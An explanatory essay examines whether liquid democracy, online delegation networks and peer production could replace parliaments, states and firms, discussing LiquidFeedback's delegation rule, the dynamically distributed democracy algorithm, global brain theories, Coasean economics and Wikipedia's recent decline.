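# Distributed delegation and online collective organisation as a replacement for existing political structures

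## What is being claimed, and what would count as replacement?

In most democracies today, citizens elect representatives every few years to make laws on their behalf. Since the late 1960s, a scattered group of economists, computer scientists and systems theorists has proposed making laws over electronic networks, with citizens voting on questions directly or lending their votes to people they choose. The more ambitious among them expect such systems, combined with markets or algorithms that compare policies, to make parliaments unnecessary. A few expect firms and nation-states to become unnecessary too.

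If the owners in an apartment building elect a board of three for two years, and the board decides about the boiler, that is representation. If any owner may vote on the boiler, or hand her vote to a neighbour who is a heating engineer and take it back the next day, that is delegation. Delegation is distributed when any member can delegate to any other and there is no fixed board. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, names two differences from ordinary representation: citizens can still vote themselves, and they choose their own representatives instead of having to accept whoever wins an election. If the engineer can also pass the votes she has collected on to somebody else, the system is usually called liquid democracy. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) discussed this passing on of votes, or transitive delegation, in 1884, according to *As Time Goes By* (2023).

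The first electronic proposals relied on television and the mainframe. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock suggested a legislature in which each representative casts as many votes as he has supporters, and in which a citizen may represent himself "by wire" while watching the broadcast. In 1969 James C. Miller III added a home console and the right to change proxies daily. Shubik (1970), in *On homo politicus and the instant referendum*, expected a similar system within ten to twenty years. He worried about its speed, so he wanted every referendum put to the public twice, at least six weeks apart. The same year, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff proposed attaching a voting device to every television set, with debates each evening and a national vote each Friday. Zacks and Harris (1971), in *The Instant Referendum*, a paper for the RAND research organisation, wanted to use two-way cable television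 to involve residents in city council votes, and predicted that active minorities would gain at the expense of both the elite and the less active majority. A year later the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *Minerva*, specified a system for mass discussion from home. In the 1992 US presidential campaign, according to Elon University's *Transforming Democracy*, Ross Perot promised electronic town meetings and wanted a national referendum to replace Congress in voting on new federal taxes. Later proposals turned to the internet. Ford (2020), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, goes back to Ford's own "delegative democracy" of 2002 and traces the phrase "liquid democracy" to a user of a long-defunct wiki, while Ito (2004), in *Emergent Democracy*, thought that blogs and similar tools would "support, change or replace" representative democracies.

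The date in Shubik's forecast passed long ago. More than forty years after the forecast, Green-Armytage remarked that it would be interesting to ask why it failed. The hardware now exists and parliaments remain, so a lack of hardware cannot have been the only obstacle.

### The strong form of the claim

Rodriguez and Pepe (2009) compare government to web search in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1*. People compiled the early web's directories by hand, until there were too many pages for any team to keep up with. An algorithm that uses the links people make between pages replaced them. Rodriguez and Pepe suspect that a society may likewise be too complex for one or a few operators to run. They hold that a "relatively simple vote distribution mechanism" could "remove the representative layers of government" and open all of a society's decisions to all of its citizens.

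The mechanism is dynamically distributed democracy, an algorithm that moves the votes of absent citizens along a network of trust until they reach people who do vote. Rodriguez and Pepe pair it with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and those who know little tend to lose money and stop betting. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote between two options almost certainly picks the better one if the voters are numerous and independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Rodriguez and Pepe intend the trust network to provide the numbers and the market to provide the knowledge. They are unsentimental about losing a familiar institution: "An implementation of a government should not be valued", only the ideals it serves.

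The companion article *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (Rodriguez and Watkins, 2009) takes the argument's historical basis from Thomas Paine. He thought that a small colony could hold its parliament under a tree, but that a large one needed representatives to act as the whole body would if it were present. If a network can compute what the whole body would have done, the elected official is no longer needed for this job. The representative becomes an ordinary citizen whom others trust, and they can withdraw that trust at any moment.

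The claim is bold but fairly narrow in scope, because it concerns how a society reaches decisions. A society without elected representatives would still have a tax office and a police force, and somebody would have to tell them the result of each vote and make sure they acted on it.

Last (2017), in *Global Commons in the Global Brain*, goes much further. The "global brain" is the hypothesis that people and computers joined by the internet are becoming one system that processes information and makes decisions. Last argues that automation and rising inequality signal a new level of control "beyond markets and nation-states", and proposes a framework for the political transition to it. The P2P Foundation's *Global Brain as Mechanism for the Global Commons* reproduces the passage describing how the new system would work. An "automated commons" would run farms, transport, energy and health care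 on machines that nobody owns privately and everybody may use. A "collaborative commons" built on it would let people offer one another skills and goods, with reputation in place of money. Last rejects a world state and puts direct democracy at the core of these institutions.

The same passage acknowledges that resources are scarce, that someone has to set up and maintain the new institutions, and that powerful interests want the opposite. Last leaves overcoming these obstacles as an unsolved "second step". The earlier article *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (Last, 2015) leaves the outcome more open. It treats the nation-state as the latest in a series of metasystem transitions, in which separate groups come under a higher level of control. Last concedes that nothing has yet superseded it and names four possible successors: regulation by a body like the United Nations, closer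 cooperation between states on the European model, a retreat to stronger local government, or a new control structure based on information technology. Only the fourth is the claim at issue here. A reader can agree with Last that nation-states cope badly with this century's problems and still expect one of the other three, which are all familiar forms of government.

Current proposals tend to make weaker claims. *Votiverse* (2026) describes a configurable voting platform for organisations and denies having solved democracy, though the platform is designed to settle disputes without any external authority. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) combines direct democracy, cryptographic proofs of voter eligibility, and Elinor Ostrom's principles for communities that manage shared resources.

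### Five claims in one

The strong claim is really five claims, and replacement needs all of them.

1. Online coordination is cheap enough. Economists use the term transaction costs for the trouble of finding partners, bargaining with them and holding them to the deal; for the owners of the building, that means finding a roofer, agreeing on a price and getting him back when the roof still leaks. Ford's point is that governments grew up around paper and personal visits, when every contact was expensive, and that networks may cut the cost by orders of magnitude. But the owners also face a collective action problem. All of them gain if enough people pay into the roof fund, and each gains more by letting the others pay. Faster messages do not remove that temptation. The thing to look for is groups that organise online and get costly contributions out of their members for years.

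2. Delegation can stand in for elected representatives. Wolff supplies a good reason to want this. Take four issues with three, four, two and three serious positions on them, and there are 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible platforms, while the voter gets a handful of candidates. Someone who can delegate issue by issue escapes the package deal. For the claim to hold, people have to use the option, and the results have to resemble what the whole membership would have chosen. The system must also count each person once. An owner who registers ten e-mail addresses for the building's online poll is carrying out a Sybil attack, that is, gaining influence by posing as many people. Wolff saw the danger in 1970 and wanted the television sets to read thumbprints.

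3. Data-driven tools can decide well. These tools include prediction markets, algorithms that match needs with offers, and AI models of what citizens want. The fair comparison is with the ministries and committees they would displace, on outcomes that somebody fixed beforehand. Choosing those outcomes is itself a political decision, which is why the slogan for Robin Hanson's version of government by prediction market is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs".

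4. The result can be enforced. Suppose the vote on the roof levy passes and one owner refuses to pay. Today the other owners can sue. An online group can expel a member or keep a deposit, and this works on people who have something to lose inside the system. The hard case is the loser who has nothing in it, or who would rather walk away.

5. Existing institutions would give way. They might do it by law. *Foundations of e-Democracy* (2017) speaks of legislation that gradually supplants representative democracy, which presumably means parliaments voting away their own powers. They might also wither from disuse. Either way, the evidence to look for is a body that gives up a power and does not take it back the first time it dislikes the result.

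Rodriguez and Pepe address the second and third of these claims. The fourth gets the least attention in the proposals, but it may well matter most. If it fails, then even if the other claims hold, people would gain at most a better way of telling the existing state what to do.

### What a political structure does

How much there is to replace depends on what governments do, and voting on laws is a small part of it. The UN Statistics Division's *Classification of the Functions of Government* sorts government transactions into ten divisions, among them defence, public order and safety, economic affairs, environmental protection, housing and health. That is a guide to where the money goes. It is less help with powers that cost little to exercise, so a different list serves better here. A political structure does six things:

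- It makes rules that bind everyone in its territory, including those who voted against them.
- It settles disputes, and its ruling is final.
- It taxes.
- It defends the territory and the people in it.
- It provides public goods, such as street lighting, which benefit people whether or not they pay.
- It decides who is a member.

The last item is easy to overlook, but someone has to decide who has a vote before anyone can count the votes. In the apartment building, the state's land register settles this, and a state court would hear the case about the roof levy. A building that abolished its board and ran everything by online delegation would still depend on the state for at least two of the six functions.

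Rodriguez and Pepe's claim therefore requires online organisation to perform the first function, or at least the deciding half of it, whereas the claim about a world after the nation-state requires it to perform all six.

### Improving, bypassing and replacing

Writers in this field often conclude that an online tool could replace decision-makers merely because people used it to influence a decision. Online organisation may improve an existing institution, bypass it or replace it, and these outcomes need to be distinguished.

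An institution is improved rather than replaced when it takes in better information or more opinions but keeps the final decision, so that officials can reject the online result and the refusal stands. Estonia's People's Assembly of 2012 is an example. Chatham House's *Technology and the Evolution of Representation* (2020) reports that citizens submitted more than 2,000 proposals, of which 15 went to parliament. Parliament accepted three and partly implemented four more. One of the resulting laws gave citizens a standing right to submit proposals, a real gain that was entirely parliament's decision. *Digital Limits of Government* (2018) similarly concludes that electronic democracy as a whole had produced incremental results by then, and no "Internet revolution" in government.

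Bypassing an institution means getting something done without it while it keeps all its powers and could still step in. Two owners who settle a noise dispute through an online mediator have bypassed the court, but either can still sue. Last's offer networks would bypass the market in the same sense for as long as their members pay rent in money. The observable sign of bypassing is that people use the institution less while its legal authority stays the same, and this can happen on a large scale without the institution being replaced.

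An institution has been replaced only when it no longer performs its function and a new arrangement performs that function for everybody the old one covered, including people who never signed up and people who were outvoted. The new arrangement must also get through a serious conflict without relying on the old institution's courts, police or money. The collapse of a government does not count as replacement if nobody then does its work.

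The test applies to each function separately, so replacement can be partial. Perot's tax referendum would have replaced Congress in one of its powers without replacing the tax collectors. If a parliament handed its final vote to a delegation network by law, the network would replace the legislature but not the rest of the state. Chatham House regards changes of this sort as possible within a liberal constitution, so long as the rule of law, independent courts, a free press and minority rights survive. Switzerland has gone far in this direction while keeping its parliament. Its citizens vote on initiatives, constitutional proposals or treaties three or four times in a typical year, and elected representatives handle the rest.

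On the test above, the Swedish project Demoex, which Green-Armytage mentions, counts as an improvement, at least in the eyes of its supporters, rather than a replacement. It won a seat on a municipal council for a representative who voted as online polls directed, so for that one seat the members' poll replaced the politician's judgement. But the seat came from an ordinary election, the other councillors could outvote its holder, and the council's authority still came from the same law.

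## Why would networks be expected to supersede states and firms?

Demoex took over one seat on one council. People who expect networks to replace states and firms altogether need a reason to think that such experiments are the start of a larger change, and they mostly offer one of two independent arguments. Systems theorists see a pattern in the long history of human organisation and expect the internet to continue it. Economists, and writers who borrow from them, start from the money, time and effort it takes to get people to work together, and some of these writers expect cheap communication to make large organisations unnecessary.

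### The argument from evolution

Most of the evolutionary argument comes from a small group of researchers associated with the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen explains that "global brain" is a metaphor for a network that no person, organisation or machine controls and whose knowledge is spread across all its parts. He thinks this network can do some of what a brain does, such as solving problems and learning.

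Heylighen describes two mechanisms by which networks can organise themselves. The first is modelled on the brain, where connections between nerve cells grow stronger with use. In the 1990s, Heylighen and Johan Bollen designed algorithms that apply this principle to hyperlinks. If many readers go from one page through a second to a third, the algorithms add a direct link from the first to the third. The second mechanism, stigmergy, is coordination through the traces that people's work leaves behind. For example, someone adds a paragraph to a short Wikipedia article, and the longer article attracts someone else who corrects a date, without anyone assigning the work.

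Both mechanisms concern knowledge. To explain how shared knowledge could lead to a new form of control, Heylighen relies on the idea of a metasystem transition, which the computer scientist Valentin Turchin introduced in 1977. Turchin predicted that humans would merge into one global being, with their nervous systems directly connected, much as single cells once joined to form multicellular organisms.

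Last applies the idea to human history and finds three transitions so far, each pairing a new way of handling information with a new source of energy. The bottom row of this table is a forecast.

| Form of control | Information medium | Energy source | People under one control | Time the transition took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band or tribe | Spoken language | Hunted and cooked meat | Typically 100 to 250 | Hundreds of thousands of years, or longer |
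| Chiefdom or kingdom | Writing | Farming | From 1,000 to as many as 100 million | Thousands of years |
| Nation-state | Printing press | Fossil fuels | Up to about 1.5 billion | Centuries |
| Possible fourth level | Internet | Solar power and other renewables | 8 to 12 billion | Unknown |

Last gives the medium a definite job in each case. Early humans needed language to coordinate a hunt and to pass on the skills for it. Farming on a large scale needed records, and the earliest written texts are mostly lists for administration and taxes. The press spread the technical knowledge that people needed to exploit coal, and the new energy then gave more people access to that knowledge. As steps, the argument goes like this:

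1. Human societies have moved to a higher level of control three times.
2. Each time, a new information medium allowed people to organise a new source of energy, and the two then strengthened each other.
3. The internet is a new medium of this kind, and solar power may be the energy source that goes with it.
4. Nation-states cope badly with the problems of this century.
5. So a fourth level of control, organised through the internet, may well supersede the nation-state, perhaps before 2050.

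Veitas and Weinbaum (2016), in *Living Cognitive Society*, reach a similar conclusion by looking only at present-day society. They name three things that make it hard to govern. Everything is connected, so the effects of a local event such as a stock market crash can spread everywhere. People react to a society that their own reactions keep changing. And information multiplies faster than any institution can process it. They argue that, under these conditions, an institution that tries to stop society from changing only makes society more fragile.

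Veitas and Weinbaum's alternative is a "Living Cognitive Society", in which families, companies, states, online pseudonyms and blockchain organisations are all "cognitive agents", each with its own view of the world. These agents constantly form and dissolve, and any hierarchy among them is only temporarily stable. The internet speeds this up by multiplying contacts, allowing new kinds of agent and giving individuals more power. Veitas and Weinbaum therefore want governance to focus on how institutions emerge, adapt and disappear, instead of on designing better ones. They call this "distributed social governance" and leave how it would work to future research.

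### Three cases, read backwards

Last's argument depends mainly on its first two premises, which rest on only three cases. Last also chose the cases by their outcome, starting from three forms of organisation that prevailed and looking for a medium and a fuel that preceded each. A fairer test would be to take every new medium and examine what followed it. The telegraph connected the continents in the nineteenth century and radio reached whole populations in the twentieth, but neither produced a new level of control above the nation-state.

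East Asia had printing by 713 and movable type by 1041, centuries before Gutenberg, but by Last's own account printing had far more profound effects in Europe. A new medium is therefore not enough by itself to produce such effects. If the surrounding society made the difference in the fifteenth century, it may do so again, so the existence of the internet is weak evidence about what comes after the nation-state.

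The energy half of the pattern is too flexible. Last expects a fourth level to run on solar power, but also counts nuclear fusion as "solar" because it imitates what happens in stars. Either solar panels or fusion reactors would therefore confirm the forecast, which makes it harder to disprove.

Even if the pattern is real, its natural continuation is a world government, which most advocates of online self-government would not want. Every transition in the table put more people under one control, and a metasystem transition by definition adds a new control above the old ones. Two of the four successors that Last considers possible, regulation by a body like the United Nations and closer cooperation between states, fit the pattern better than a leaderless network does, and the retreat to local government would break it. Veitas and Weinbaum reject world government because they think no stable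 structure can keep up with the pace of change. So the two evolutionary arguments, though they seem to support each other, lead to different conclusions about whether the next form of organisation has a centre.

Other writers in this tradition leave the matter open. *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance* (Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2017) contrasts the Marxist vision of a "withering away of the state" with the possibility of a centrally managed economy in which an artificial general intelligence acts as "Nanny" in place of a committee of politicians.

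Last partly answers the point about larger centres by arguing that control systems can grow without becoming more centralised. Nation-states are the biggest control systems in history, but they are typically less centralised than the great agricultural empires, and their citizens have more say. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) goes further and expects hierarchies to decline as technology removes friction from society. Heylighen compares global society to a living body, most of whose processes run without a central planner. In reply to readers who are reminded of totalitarianism, Heylighen argues that the model implies more freedom and diversity.

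But Heylighen also gives the social body an immune system, which deals with outside invaders and with members who stop obeying the rules. Its basic components are the police, the justice system and the army. Heylighen's model therefore keeps the parts of a state that would be hardest to replace with a network.

### The free-rider problem

Heylighen takes the difficulty of a metasystem transition more seriously than many enthusiasts do. Biologists broadly agree that such transitions are rare, because a group of cooperators attracts free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing, and the group needs some way to control them. Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism, and criticises earlier writers who assumed that a global mind would emerge once enough people were in contact. One of them had compared the world's population, then approaching ten billion, with the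 number of neurons in a brain, but the accepted number of neurons has since risen to about a hundred billion.

Heylighen gives three reasons why people can overcome the free-rider problem. The first is pressure to conform. In a group whose members are in close touch, a free rider is usually a minority of one and gives in to the majority. Groups with cooperative rules then do better than others, and cooperation spreads as communication does. This works in a village, but on the internet a person who dislikes a group's rules can leave immediately and find many others who dislike them too.

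The second reason comes from the evolutionary writer John Stewart. A warlord who seizes a community to exploit it will discover that he is safer from rivals if the community thrives, so he has an interest in suppressing theft and internal conflict. Police, courts and governments arise from such interests. This may well explain why states exist, but it gives no reason to expect them to disappear.

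The third reason is that knowledge does not run out when people share it. Copying an encyclopedia article leaves the original intact, and the writer may gain a reputation, corrections and useful suggestions. The temptation to free-ride on such goods is weak, and Heylighen's case is strongest for them. It does not extend to a roof, a hospital or an army, because an owner who puts a euro into the roof fund no longer has it.

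### Do hierarchies fail when things speed up?

Veitas and Weinbaum's central claim is empirical, but they support it with concepts and examples rather than measurements. One of their examples weakens the claim. A traveller used to memorise her route or carry a printed map. With a map on her phone, she can change her plans when a flight is late, so she is more flexible and depends less on a fixed plan and more on outside information. But of the three map services they mention, only OpenStreetMap is made by volunteers. Google and Apple, both very large hierarchies, make the other two.

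Their discussion of surveillance raises the same difficulty. They use Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked US National Security Agency secrets in 2013, as their example of how much power one person can now have over a state. They also observe that the same technology served both total surveillance and free expression, and they think people's worldviews determine the direction of change more than the technology does. If so, the spread of the internet alone is not a reason to expect hierarchies to lose. An agency that can read a whole population's messages has gained at least as much from cheap communication as the population has.

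Last acknowledges the limits of the evolutionary argument, admitting to "more questions than answers" about what the next form of control would be. In the abstract of a companion article, *Information-energy metasystem model*, Last (2015) writes that a fourth transition depends largely on "our own ability and willingness" to change the structures of control. This makes the transition a political programme, which people may reject.

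### The argument from cost

The economic argument begins with *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), which asked why companies exist if markets work so well. Other economists taught that prices coordinate production without anybody in charge. Yet a worker who moves from one department of a company to another does so because somebody ordered him to, not because of prices.

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and often they cannot say in advance exactly what they will need. An employment contract avoids much of this. The worker agrees, for a wage, to follow the employer's instructions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later. As a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes and each additional task costs more to organise. It stops growing when organising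 one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing on the market.

The internet makes markets cheaper to use, but by Coase's reasoning it need not make firms smaller. He expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms, because they made it easier to manage people at a distance. In a footnote he added that most inventions lower both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising work within a firm, so their effect on firm size depends on which cost falls further.

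Suppose a property manager needs one repair a week. Finding a tradesman, agreeing on a price and checking the work takes 40 euros' worth of her time. Supervising a handyman on the payroll costs 30 euros a repair, so she employs one. Then an online marketplace cuts the first cost to 15 euros and scheduling software cuts the second to 20, so she lets the handyman go and uses the market. If the software had cut the cost of supervision to 10 euros instead, she would have kept him and might have taken on the repairs for the building next door. AI agents that bargain on their owners' behalf could likewise favour either arrangement, since a large company could use them too.

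Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, described a way of organising work that uses neither prices nor managers, which he called peer production. Thousands of programmers had built Linux, the core of a free operating system, this way. Most had no boss telling them to take part, and nobody paid them by the task. Benkler also found peer production well beyond software. Tens of thousands of people had mapped craters on Mars in five-minute sessions, work normally done by full-time scientists. Forty thousand volunteers had compiled a directory of the web, which Benkler judged more efficient than Yahoo's.

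Benkler's first reason why volunteers can sometimes do better than a company is that people who choose their own tasks can use what they know about themselves. An employer has to describe a job and a worker well enough to write a contract, and the description always leaves something out, such as the fact that a programmer on the other side of the world spent last weekend on the same bug. The second reason is that employees mostly work with their own firm's resources and colleagues, whereas anyone can try any task in an open project.

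Benkler also sets conditions. The work has to divide into modules, some of them small enough for a person with little time to spare, and somebody must be able to put the pieces together with little effort or expense. The product is information or culture, and many people already have the equipment for making it, essentially a computer and a connection. Even then, Benkler accepts that a hierarchy sometimes puts the pieces together, and cites the legal scholar David McGowan on the Linux kernel as an example.

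Clay Shirky extended the point from production to groups in general in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008). Every organisation costs something to run, so many things that people would value are left undone because they would cost more to manage than they are worth. One of Shirky's examples is a parade on Coney Island whose spectators posted their photographs online under a common label, assembling a collection that no newspaper would have paid for. Nobody lost a job, because nobody had been doing that work. Shirky considered sharing the easiest thing for such groups to do and collective action the hardest, because collective action requires the group's decision to bind each member.

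### From firms to states

None of these three writers claims that networks will replace the state. To reach that conclusion from their work, somebody has to add a premise:

1. Firms exist because markets are costly to use.
2. Networks let people organise some work without either firms or markets.
3. As communication gets cheaper, the range of such work grows.
4. States, like firms, exist because coordination is expensive.
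5. So networks will take over the work of firms, and in time the work of states.

The third premise holds only if the cost of organising through a network falls faster than the cost of managing a hierarchy, as Coase's footnote implies. The fourth premise is the bigger problem. Ford's remark that governments grew up around paper and personal visits is true of government offices, but it explains less convincingly why people obey governments.

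Coase remarked that a manager who plans a factory's work and a state that plans an industry face similar problems, except that the state imposes its plan, whereas firms arise voluntarily because they are more efficient. Workers who dislike a firm's instructions can resign, but taxpayers cannot opt out of the tax system while staying where they live. Benkler deliberately left the state out of the comparison and discussed only production by markets and firms.

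Easier communication reduces some of the difficulties that make people turn to a state, such as finding out whether a stranger is honest. It also reduces the state's own costs. A tax office that receives everybody's salary data electronically needs fewer inspectors than one that has to visit employers and read their ledgers. Proponents can reply that membership of a political community should become as voluntary as a job. This is the ambition of "network states", online communities that hope to acquire territory, and of offer networks, which would match people's needs and skills without money. Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017), in *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, are optimistic that offer networks could be the basis of a more sustainable society. Network states and offer networks are plans for new institutions, however, and the history of free software is not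 evidence that they would work.

### How peer production has fared

For firms, at least, a good part of the prediction has come true in the more than twenty years since it was made. The best example of a network replacing firms is Wikipedia, which is written by volunteers and was less than two years old when Benkler's article came out. By October 2026 it had 68 million articles, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), and commercial encyclopedias had long since lost most of their readers to it.

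The Open Directory Project, a volunteer web directory that Benkler admired, closed in 2017, years after search engines had made it unnecessary. Google gained most from this change. Linux runs on most of the world's servers, and anyone may still use and change its code, but companies such as Intel, Google and Red Hat now pay most of the people who develop its core.

In *The Decline of the Digital Commons*, Stalder (2026) traces the wider idea of a digital commons over the same period. A digital commons is a body of information, such as an encyclopedia or a program, that a community maintains and others may freely use. In the late 1990s, people's hopes for it ranged from a revival of liberal markets to the end of capitalism, but nearly all expected it to change society. Stalder writes that digital capitalism absorbed the commons during the 2010s, though not completely, and that people kept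 contributing in everyday life. Stalder now thinks the commercial spread of AI threatens many of these everyday practices.

Wikipedia's figures partly fit this account. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, compares 2016 with 2025. Yearly page views of the foundation's projects fell from 194 to 177 billion while internet users rose from 3.3 to 6 billion. New registrations fell from 317,000 to 202,000 a month. But the number of edits rose by 37%, and Henner considers the encyclopedia better than ever.

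Henner reads these numbers as a warning that a shrinking group is doing more and more of the work. There are now about twice as many edits for each new account as in 2016, though Henner concedes that better tools against vandalism may explain some of this. The growth of the internet is also a demanding comparison, because many of the new users speak languages in which Wikipedia has always had few articles. Hindi, for example, has some 600 million speakers and 160,000 articles. Even so, there is reason for concern, because Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers and is losing both.

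It is unclear how much of the loss is due to AI. Pew Research Center reports that human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, and that the Wikimedia Foundation blames chatbots and AI summaries in search results. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper that estimates Google's summaries reduced Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%; Google disputes the measure. Henner thinks that AI has accelerated a decline with older causes, including younger people's habit of scrolling instead of searching.

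As Henner says, Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever through search engines, voice assistants and chatbots, so the project may be spreading knowledge better than its page views suggest. But it is doing worse as a rival to companies, because readers now get the volunteers' work through those companies. *Mining the commons*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes an arrangement in which the commons supply raw material and legitimacy while the AI platforms "capture the margins". The free licence, which let volunteers work without a firm, also allows firms to reuse what they produce without involving them.

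The Wikimedia Foundation has started to act more like a business. According to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), it charges companies such as Google and Meta for bulk access to its articles, and slows down some programs that copy its pages. China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since 2019, and repressive governments have sent volunteer editors to penal colonies. The foundation is expanding its human rights team to protect its volunteers, and has raised its lobbying budget.

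## How does delegation through a network work?

Wikipedia's editors can improve an article without majority agreement, but a law needs a single decision for everybody. The designers of delegation networks want that decision to reflect the views of people who had no time to study the question, too. LiquidFeedback, which researchers often treat as the standard implementation of liquid democracy, gives an absent member's whole vote to one delegate. Dynamically distributed democracy, which Rodriguez and Watkins propose as a substitute for elected representatives, can split the vote among several delegates.

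### The LiquidFeedback rule

LiquidFeedback is a program with which the members of an organisation discuss proposals and vote on them. Its developers, Jan Behrens, Axel Kistner, Andreas Nitsche and Björn Swierczek, began designing it around 2009 and explain its rule in *The Principles of LiquidFeedback* (2014). For a single issue, it works like this:

1. Each member may name one delegate for the whole organisation, another for a subject area such as heating, and another for this issue alone. The most specific choice applies.
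2. A member who votes in person suspends her own delegation for that vote. "A proxy can not vote in the presence of the principal", as the developers put it.
3. If a member does not vote, his vote goes to his delegate, along with any votes that other people have delegated to him.
4. If the delegate does not vote either, the whole bundle moves on to her delegate, and so on until it reaches somebody who votes.
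5. That person's ballot counts once for herself and once for each vote that has reached her.

Members can also change or withdraw a delegation at any time, but they need not do so just to vote themselves, because voting directly suspends the delegation automatically and temporarily. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) adds that the suspension covers only the activity the member takes part in. LiquidFeedback counts delegated support during the discussion as well as in the final vote. An owner who argues about the boiler on Monday and forgets to vote on Friday has suspended her delegation only for the discussion, so her delegate still votes on her behalf.

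In the first step, somebody has to decide whether insulating the roof counts as "heating" or "finance". This choice is political because it determines whose delegates vote. In LiquidFeedback, the person making the proposal picks the subject area. The organisation needs its own rules against abuse, which the software does not enforce.

Critics object mainly to the fourth step, because it can give many votes to someone whom few members chose. The developers reply that people often cannot tell who the expert is but do know somebody who can. They also think a ban on passing votes on would fail. For example, a woman might hold 30 delegations, 20 of them from people who have forbidden her to pass their votes on. If she delegates to an expert, he receives 11 votes, including her own. If she telephones him instead and votes as he would, his position gets all 31, so the ban would favour members who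 have time for telephone calls.

The developers also argue that chains make powerful delegates easier to control. A politician who casts nine votes, eight of them delegated to her directly, keeps most of them until five people withdraw. If the votes reached her through intermediaries, two withdrawals can take five votes from her. In *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback*, Swierczek (2012) likewise points out that anyone along a chain can break it. But an intermediary who can take four votes away from the politician can also give them to her without asking the three other people they belong to.

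### Cycles and absent delegates

Delegations can form a circle, as when three owners each name the next as delegate. If none of them votes, all three votes are lost. If one votes, her own delegation is suspended and she casts the other two votes along with her own. If two vote, the third owner's vote goes to the delegate she named. In every case, each vote counts at most once. *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2021) reports that some active members form circles deliberately, in case they forget to vote.

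A chain that ends with an absent member is a more serious problem. If the last person in it neither votes nor delegates, all the votes passed to him go unused. Behrens and colleagues oppose having a program fix this automatically, because they expect members to notice who has let them down and choose someone else, and fear that an automatic fix would stop them from learning. This is a reasonable hope for a club that votes every week, but it is less reassuring for a single important decision, such as whether to sell the club's building.

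*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) tested a remedy in simulations. Each member ranks up to three delegates and may add a fallback ballot, which counts only if all those delegates fail. The simulations used ballots from twenty participatory budgeting elections, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money, and removed the 30% of delegates who held the most delegations. With single delegates, 26% of votes went uncounted. With ranked delegates and fallback ballots, only the missing delegates' own votes went uncounted. These were 3% of all votes, since delegates made up a tenth of the electorate.

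The fallback ballot accounts for much of the reduction in uncounted votes. Without it, 17% of votes still went uncounted even when members ranked their delegates. But a member has to decide how she would vote in order to fill in a fallback ballot, and delegation was supposed to spare her that decision.

LiquidFeedback's developers have another reason for doing without ranked delegates. *Circular Delegations* (Behrens, 2015) relies on a proof that any system with ranked delegates that meets a few basic conditions must either treat direct and delegating voters differently or sometimes produce "negative voting weight", where an extra vote for an option hurts it. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2022) compared several rules in experiments and found a trade-off between keeping delegation chains short and giving members the delegates they prefer. An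 organisation could still choose to allow backup delegates, since it may well prefer occasional negative voting weight to losing a quarter of its votes.

### Dynamically distributed democracy

Rodriguez and Watkins describe their algorithm with five quantities, for a population of n citizens:

- x lists the citizens' political tendencies. Each is a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for a fully Republican outlook in the United States and 1 for a fully Democratic one.
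- A is a table of trust. The entry in row i and column j is the share of citizen i's trust that goes to citizen j, and each row adds up to 1.
- a records who is taking part, with 1 for a citizen who votes and 0 for one who does not.
- π is the vote power that each citizen holds at the moment.
- y is the vote power that has come to rest with each voter.

Every citizen starts with π = 1/n and y = 0. The program then repeats three operations, in which ∘ means multiplying two lists entry by entry:

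1. y ← y + (π ∘ a). Citizens who vote keep the power they hold.
2. π ← π ∘ (1 − a). That power leaves circulation.
3. π ← Aᵀπ. All other power moves along its holders' outgoing links, in proportion to their trust.

The program stops when the entries of y add up to nearly 1. These steps follow Rodriguez and Watkins's prose explanation rather than their pseudocode, which starts π at 0 and multiplies by A instead of its transpose Aᵀ. Run as printed, the pseudocode would leave everybody without power. The group's tendency is the average of the voters' tendencies, weighted by y. In a vote between two options, the side with more power wins.

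For example, suppose five owners have to decide on the roof levy. Anna and Boris vote, and the other three delegate. Carla gives 0.8 of her trust to Anna and 0.2 to David. David trusts only Boris, and Emma trusts only Carla. The table includes both the voting power that has reached Anna or Boris and the power still being passed on.

| | Anna | Boris | Carla | David | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
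| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After round 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, Carla sends 0.16 to Anna and 0.04 to David, David sends his 0.20 to Boris, and Emma sends her 0.20 to Carla. In the second round, Carla divides Emma's power the same way she divided her own. The last 0.04 reaches Boris through David.

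Under the LiquidFeedback rule, Carla has to choose one delegate. If she picks Anna, Anna carries three votes (her own, Carla's and Emma's) and Boris carries two. If Carla votes in person instead, Anna has one vote, while Boris and Carla have two each. Dynamically distributed democracy gives the same proportions in that case, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, because Carla keeps all the voting power that reaches her.

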